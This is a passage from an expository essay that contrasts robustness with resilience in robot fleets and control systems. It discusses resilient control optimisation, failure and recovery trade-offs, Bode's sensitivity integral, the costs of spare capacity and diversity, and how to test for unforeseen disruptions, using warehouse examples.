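Under Alderson and Doyle's definition of robustness, given in the first section, the designer chooses both the property and the set of perturbations. A sceptic can choose "the fleet is back at 95% of its normal rate within ten minutes" as the property, and "the breakdown of any one robot at any moment" as the set. A fleet that meets this description is robust by definition, even if it reorganises completely to recover. Alderson and Doyle also use the word this broadly. They treat reliability as robustness to component failures, and even evolvability as the robustness of lineages to changes over long periods, so their usage also covers a fleet that recovers by rerouting its robots.

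Excluding reorganisation from robustness, as the first section did, is therefore a convention, and it is hard to apply. When a program reroutes robots around a blockage, it changes which robot goes where but not its own rules, so engineers can disagree about whether the fleet reorganised.

The need for testing also seems to support the sceptic's view. A claim of resilience that nobody can test is empty, and every test uses particular disturbances. Even (n, a, b)-resilience, the checkable definition in the seventh section, starts from a list of disruptions. Once a tester has specified a disturbance, a designer can add it to the set that the system must be robust to. No test can include a disruption that nobody foresaw.

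### Measures before, during and after a disruption

Prorok and colleagues reply that a design fixed in advance cannot cover disturbances outside its model. They divide protective measures by when the robots or their designers take account of the disturbance:

| Measure | How it works | Warehouse example | Disturbances outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (pre-operative) | The designers assume a disturbance and fix a plan for it | Robots always keep two metres apart in case a wheel slips | Not covered |
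| During (intra-operative) | The robots update their picture of the disturbance as they work, and change their plan to match | Robots measure how far their wheels slip today and adjust the gap | Covered if the robots can revise the model itself |
| After (post-operative) | The designers or the robots learn from recorded runs | The logs show that wheels slip beside the cold store, and the next version allows for it | Covered from the next run on |

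A measure taken before a disruption has drawbacks even if no disruption occurs. For example, a system designed to withstand five adversaries behaves the same way when there are none.

Their argument is true by definition, because a design takes account only of the disturbances in its model. But a fixed design can survive things its designers never imagined. Dijkstra's token ring, in the fifth section, recovers from any scrambling of the robots' numbers, whatever the cause, because the proof covers every state the numbers can be in. The designer had to list only the possible outcomes, which is a much shorter list than the possible causes.

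A system's design also limits how it can respond during a disruption. A robot can revise its picture of the world only in ways that its sensors and software allow. A fleet that adjusts the gaps between its robots when floors are slippery will not work out that somebody has swapped the labels on two shelves. In principle, then, the sceptic is right that an adaptive fleet is just robust to a larger set of disturbances. But nobody can write down this set beforehand, so nobody can check a design against it.

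### A controller that relaxes its own requirements

Chamon, Amice and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Control*, give a different reason for distinguishing resilience from robustness. A robust controller selects the best-performing plan that meets all requirements with at least a stated probability, such as 90%. If the requirements are too strict, no such plan exists. If one exists, the method does not account for what happens in the remaining cases.

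Their resilient controller may miss a requirement, but pays a price that depends on how far it misses. It solves this problem:

minimise J(z) + E[h(s(ξ))], subject to gᵢ(z, ξ) ≤ sᵢ(ξ) for every requirement i and every disturbance ξ

Here z is the plan and J(z) is the quantity to be minimized, for instance energy use. Requirement i holds if gᵢ is zero or less, so sᵢ(ξ) is the amount by which the plan may miss it under disturbance ξ. The function h gives the penalty for missing requirements, and E averages it over the disturbances. At the best solution, allowing a slightly larger miss would reduce J by as much as it would increase the average penalty. If the penalty grows with the square of the miss, the controller relaxes a requirement more when that requirement is harder to meet and when the disturbance is rarer.

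Suppose two plans for the warehouse cost the same to run. Plan A falls 50 boxes short on 10% of days, and plan B falls 5 boxes short on 15% of days. A robust controller that allows a 10% chance of failure must choose A. A resilient controller that penalizes the square of the shortfall chooses B, because the expected penalty is 0.15 × 5² = 3.75 for B and 0.10 × 50² = 250 for A.

In one simulation by Chamon and colleagues, a drone has to fly down a hallway to a target behind a box of unknown mass. Under the robust plan, which allowed a 10% chance of failure, the drone reached the target only when the box was light. Under the resilient plan, it exceeded its thrust limit and pushed a medium box almost all the way. With a heavy box, the resilient plan dropped the requirement to reach the target, and the drone stopped short. The resilient plan also used extra thrust at the start, when it didn't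 have to, because this improved performance. The resilient plan would not help if the motors physically could not exceed the thrust limit.

Chamon and colleagues conclude that robust and resilient control optimise different objectives, and that robustness and resilience are distinct properties. But they also prove that if the controller incurs the same penalty for every violation, however small, the resilient problem gives the same plan as a robust one with some permitted chance of failure. Robust control is then a special case of resilient control. A sceptic can accept this and say that the resilient controller is robust in a graded sense, but engineers will still build different machines depending on whether the penalty is fixed or increases with the size of the violation.

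The method also does little to address unforeseen events. In its basic form, it chooses one plan before the disturbance arrives, and it requires knowing how likely each disturbance is. The drone replans at every step only in the last simulation. There, a gust pushes it towards a wall, and it exceeds its thrust limit to stay in the safe zone, even though it predicts an overshoot on the other side. Without these violations, it would have hit the wall.

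Some requirements should never be relaxed. Chamon and colleagues sketch a controller that keeps a few requirements fixed and can relax the rest, but this combined problem is much harder, and they do not solve it.

### Failing less often or recovering faster

Zhu and Başar (2024), in *Disentangling Resilience from Robustness*, divide the same timeline into three stages. Before the event, the system tries to prevent failure. In the interim stage, performance falls and the system responds. Afterwards, it recovers to an acceptable level. Their simplest model has only two modes, working and failed. Let p be the probability that a working system fails in a given hour, and r the probability that a failed one recovers. In the long run, it works for a share

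r/(p + r)

of the time. Robustness lowers p and resilience raises r. With p = 2% and r = 20%, the system works 91% of the time. Halving p raises this to 95%, and so does doubling r. But the fleet with the lower p fails after about 100 hours of work and stays down for 5 hours on average, while the one with the higher r fails after about 50 hours and is down for 2.5. A warehouse of frozen food that spoils in four hours would probably prefer quick repairs. One where each breakdown can injure somebody would prefer fewer breakdowns.

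Zhu and Başar propose sorting events into those the system must withstand and those it may recover from, to keep the total cost down. Power grids commonly have to withstand the loss of any one component. Whether a grid must also withstand the loss of two is a choice, which may differ between a military base and a suburb. In a study they describe, by Chen, Touati and Zhu, a designer has one budget for strengthening a network's links before a disaster and repairing them afterwards. The best plan is to build a minimal network and save most of the budget for repairs if the expected disaster is severe, and to spend most of it on a strong network from the start if the disaster is mild.

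They also describe these choices as games. Robust control is a game against nature, in which disturbances are as bad as known limits allow. Resilient control is a game against an opponent that has its own goals and may hide them, with separate phases before and after the attack. Each game still requires a model of the opponent, so the sceptic can again reply that the opponent's options form a set. The models are more useful for dividing a budget than for defining "robustness" and "resilience".

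### Why a wider set has a price

The sceptic can add a disturbance to the set by writing one more line, but the engineer has to pay for it. Bode's integral, a classic result of control theory, gives an exact example. Feedback reduces the error from some disturbances and enlarges the error from others, depending on how fast they vary. For each frequency, let S be the error with feedback divided by the error without it. Then, as Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, explain,

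∫ ln|S| dω = 0, from frequency zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces errors and positive where it enlarges them, so the two areas in this sketch are equal:

```
feedback    |                .--._
enlarges    |               /  B  `--..___
errors      |              /              ```---...
------------+-------------/------------------------>  faster
feedback    |           .'                            disturbances
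reduces     |     A   .'
errors      |      .-'
            |    .'
```

Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place raises it in another. Suppose a warehouse robot drives back towards its path at k metres per second for every metre it is off, and its motor takes about a second to respond. A push that repeats every 12.6 seconds would move an uncorrected robot 10 centimetres off its path. With k = 1 the error is 6.2 centimetres, and with k = 4 it is 1.5. Now suppose the push repeats every 3.1 seconds and would still move an uncorrected robot 10 centimetres. The error is then 12.4 centimetres with k = 1 and 22.4 with k = 4, because the correction arrives too late and adds to the push.

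The two areas are equal only for linear systems that are stable without feedback and whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies. If the system is unstable without feedback, such as a stick balanced upright, area B must be larger than A. If the response falls off more slowly, A can be larger, as in one of Emami-Naeini and de Roover's examples. A designer can also spread the enlargement thinly over very high frequencies, but this requires equipment that responds impractically fast.

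Alderson and Doyle see this as one case of a general pattern they call "robust yet fragile". They argue that most of the complexity in living things and advanced technology exists to provide robustness, and that the added controls create new fragilities, which require more controls. For example, the controls that supplied hunter-gatherers' brains with glucose during fasting also involve insulin resistance and fat storage, which now contribute to diabetes and obesity. The AWS outage in the third section also fits the pattern, since the automatic switching meant to protect customers from faulty machines removed healthy ones.

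The general claim that robustness brings new fragility has less support than the theorem. Bode's integral applies to feedback loops, and there is no comparable formula for a fleet of robots. Alderson and Doyle themselves note that the known limits in control, communication and computing rest on different assumptions and do not yet form one theory. Some robustness also comes without an obvious new fragility. For example, a passing lane protects the fleet from a blocked aisle, and its main drawback is the floor space it takes up.

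### What readiness costs on an ordinary day

Resilience has its own bill, mostly for resources that do nothing useful until something goes wrong.

Spare capacity is the easiest requirement to calculate. If n equal robots must maintain their full rate after losing f, then f/n of their capacity is normally idle. Preparing for the loss of one robot leaves 25% of capacity idle in a fleet of four, but only 5% in a fleet of twenty. Large groups therefore need a smaller share of spare capacity, unless a shared fault stops many robots at once. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, warns that organisations under pressure to produce tend to cut such reserves without noticing what they were for.

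Diversity means more kinds of spare parts, software and training, and it also changes which agents fail. Suppose that ten identical robots each withstand a shock of up to 10 units, so a shock of 9 stops none of them and a shock of 11 stops all ten. If their limits instead range from 5.5 to 14.5 in steps of one, a shock of 9 stops four robots and a shock of 11 stops six. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, describes the same effect in models of spreading failures. Similar agents collapse together once a shock passes a threshold, while in a varied group the sturdier agents stop the cascade.

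A fleet that is ready to reorganise needs sensors, communication and planning time, and it will sometimes reorganise unnecessarily. If each false alarm delays the fleet by five minutes and there are two in each shift, the fleet loses 200 minutes over twenty shifts. That is more time than it saves if the only benefit is to shorten one breakdown a month by three hours. Schweitzer makes a similar point about human organisations, where managers who can restructure easily may do so all the time and make the organisation less stable.

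Resilience may also have an indirect downside. The IRGC (2018), a risk-governance centre, lists failure to discourage inappropriate risk-taking as a possible drawback of resilience.

### When a bad state is the resilient one

As the first section noted, a gridlocked warehouse can be resilient in Holling's sense. So can a team of language models that keep confirming the same false claim to one another. Schweitzer suggests that this pattern is common in society, where well-functioning arrangements tend to be unstable while corrupt administrations and failed states tend to last. He supports this with examples and schematic curves, not measurements, and it has obvious exceptions, such as long-lived democracies. Still, his argument is a good reason not to treat resilience as a score to maximise.

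Some protections guard bad states as well as good ones. Suppose nine of ten robots must agree before the fleet changes its route plan. Two faulty robots then cannot replace a good plan with a bad one, but if the plan is already bad, they can block its repair. If only six votes were needed, two faulty robots could do neither on their own, though a larger faulty group could do both.

Schweitzer distinguishes between doing more of the same and changing the system itself. Subsidising a declining industry is more of the same, while abolishing its regulations to see which ones it needs changes the system. Changing the system is riskier, and he does not claim that anyone can know in advance which approach will work. For a group of machines, the equivalent question is whether somebody outside the group can override it. In the AWS case, engineers ended two of the loops by limiting incoming work and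 turning off an automatic response.

### Systems with no old state to return to

Most of the measures in the seventh section compare a disrupted group's performance with its normal performance. Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling social resilience*, argue that this makes little sense for social organisations such as teams of software developers. Members join and leave, tasks change, and the next shock often comes before the team has dealt with the last, so no past state is a natural target for recovery. Some shocks are also beneficial, since the departure of established members makes room for newcomers.

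They therefore propose calculating, at any moment, how robust the team's network of relationships is and how many options it has for change. These two properties can conflict. Following earlier work in ecology, they note that a tightly connected system has fewer ways to respond to a disturbance, so beyond some point adding connections makes it less resilient.

Schweitzer illustrates the idea with Switzerland, where 50.3% of voters rejected closer ties with the European Union in 1992. The country then spent years negotiating separate agreements, and free movement of persons came into effect in 2002. In his account, the Swiss are now broadly satisfied with an arrangement that is neither the old one nor the one the losing side wanted. (His graph of their satisfaction is an illustration, not survey data.)

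He also suggests that a volatile system can be resilient if it returns to a repeating cycle instead of a fixed point. The sceptic has a point here, because mathematicians already study the stability of cycles. It is harder to define failure for a system that has no normal state. An organisation can fail while it still exists, as when a software team keeps holding meetings long after it has stopped producing software, so somebody has to set a minimum standard. Warehouse owners routinely do this, so the argument applies less to their robots than to the people who run the building.

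### What the choice of word changes

Some of the dispute is only about words. Woods (2015) sorted the uses of "resilience" into four groups, one of which was simply a synonym for robustness. Both words fit the internet's recovery from the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks disabled an exchange point in New York that handled 70% of transatlantic internet traffic, yet global routing was back to normal within hours, as Schweitzer and colleagues recount. The internet was resilient because traffic took new routes after an event nobody had planned for. It was also robust to the loss of links, since engineers had designed the routing rules in advance to work around missing links and had built in spare ones. An engineer would learn the same lesson from either description.

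The dispute matters when it changes what designers write into the specification. A specification for robustness alone lists disturbances and limits. One for resilience also states which requirements the system may relax, in what order and with what penalty, and how much of the budget to keep for repairs. For example, if a fleet must either miss the lorry or exceed its speed limit, the owner should have decided beforehand which is preferable.

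It also changes the tests. A robustness test can stop at the edge of the stated set of disturbances, but a resilience test has to go past it and record how performance falls. Woods calls a system brittle if it collapses suddenly beyond its limits. The filter in the fifth section is brittle in this sense, because it protected five robots fully against one faulty member and not at all against two. Some operators of large computer services deliberately cause small failures, even during important periods, to find out how their staff and software cope near the limits.

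Testers can also answer the sceptic's objection that every test uses a foreseen disturbance, because the people who foresee it need not be the system's designers. One group can draw up a large pool of disruptions, show the designers half and test the system on the other half. The result measures how well the system handles disruptions its designers did not prepare for. It applies only to disruptions like those in the pool, and each round of testing needs a new pool, because the designers will have seen the old one.
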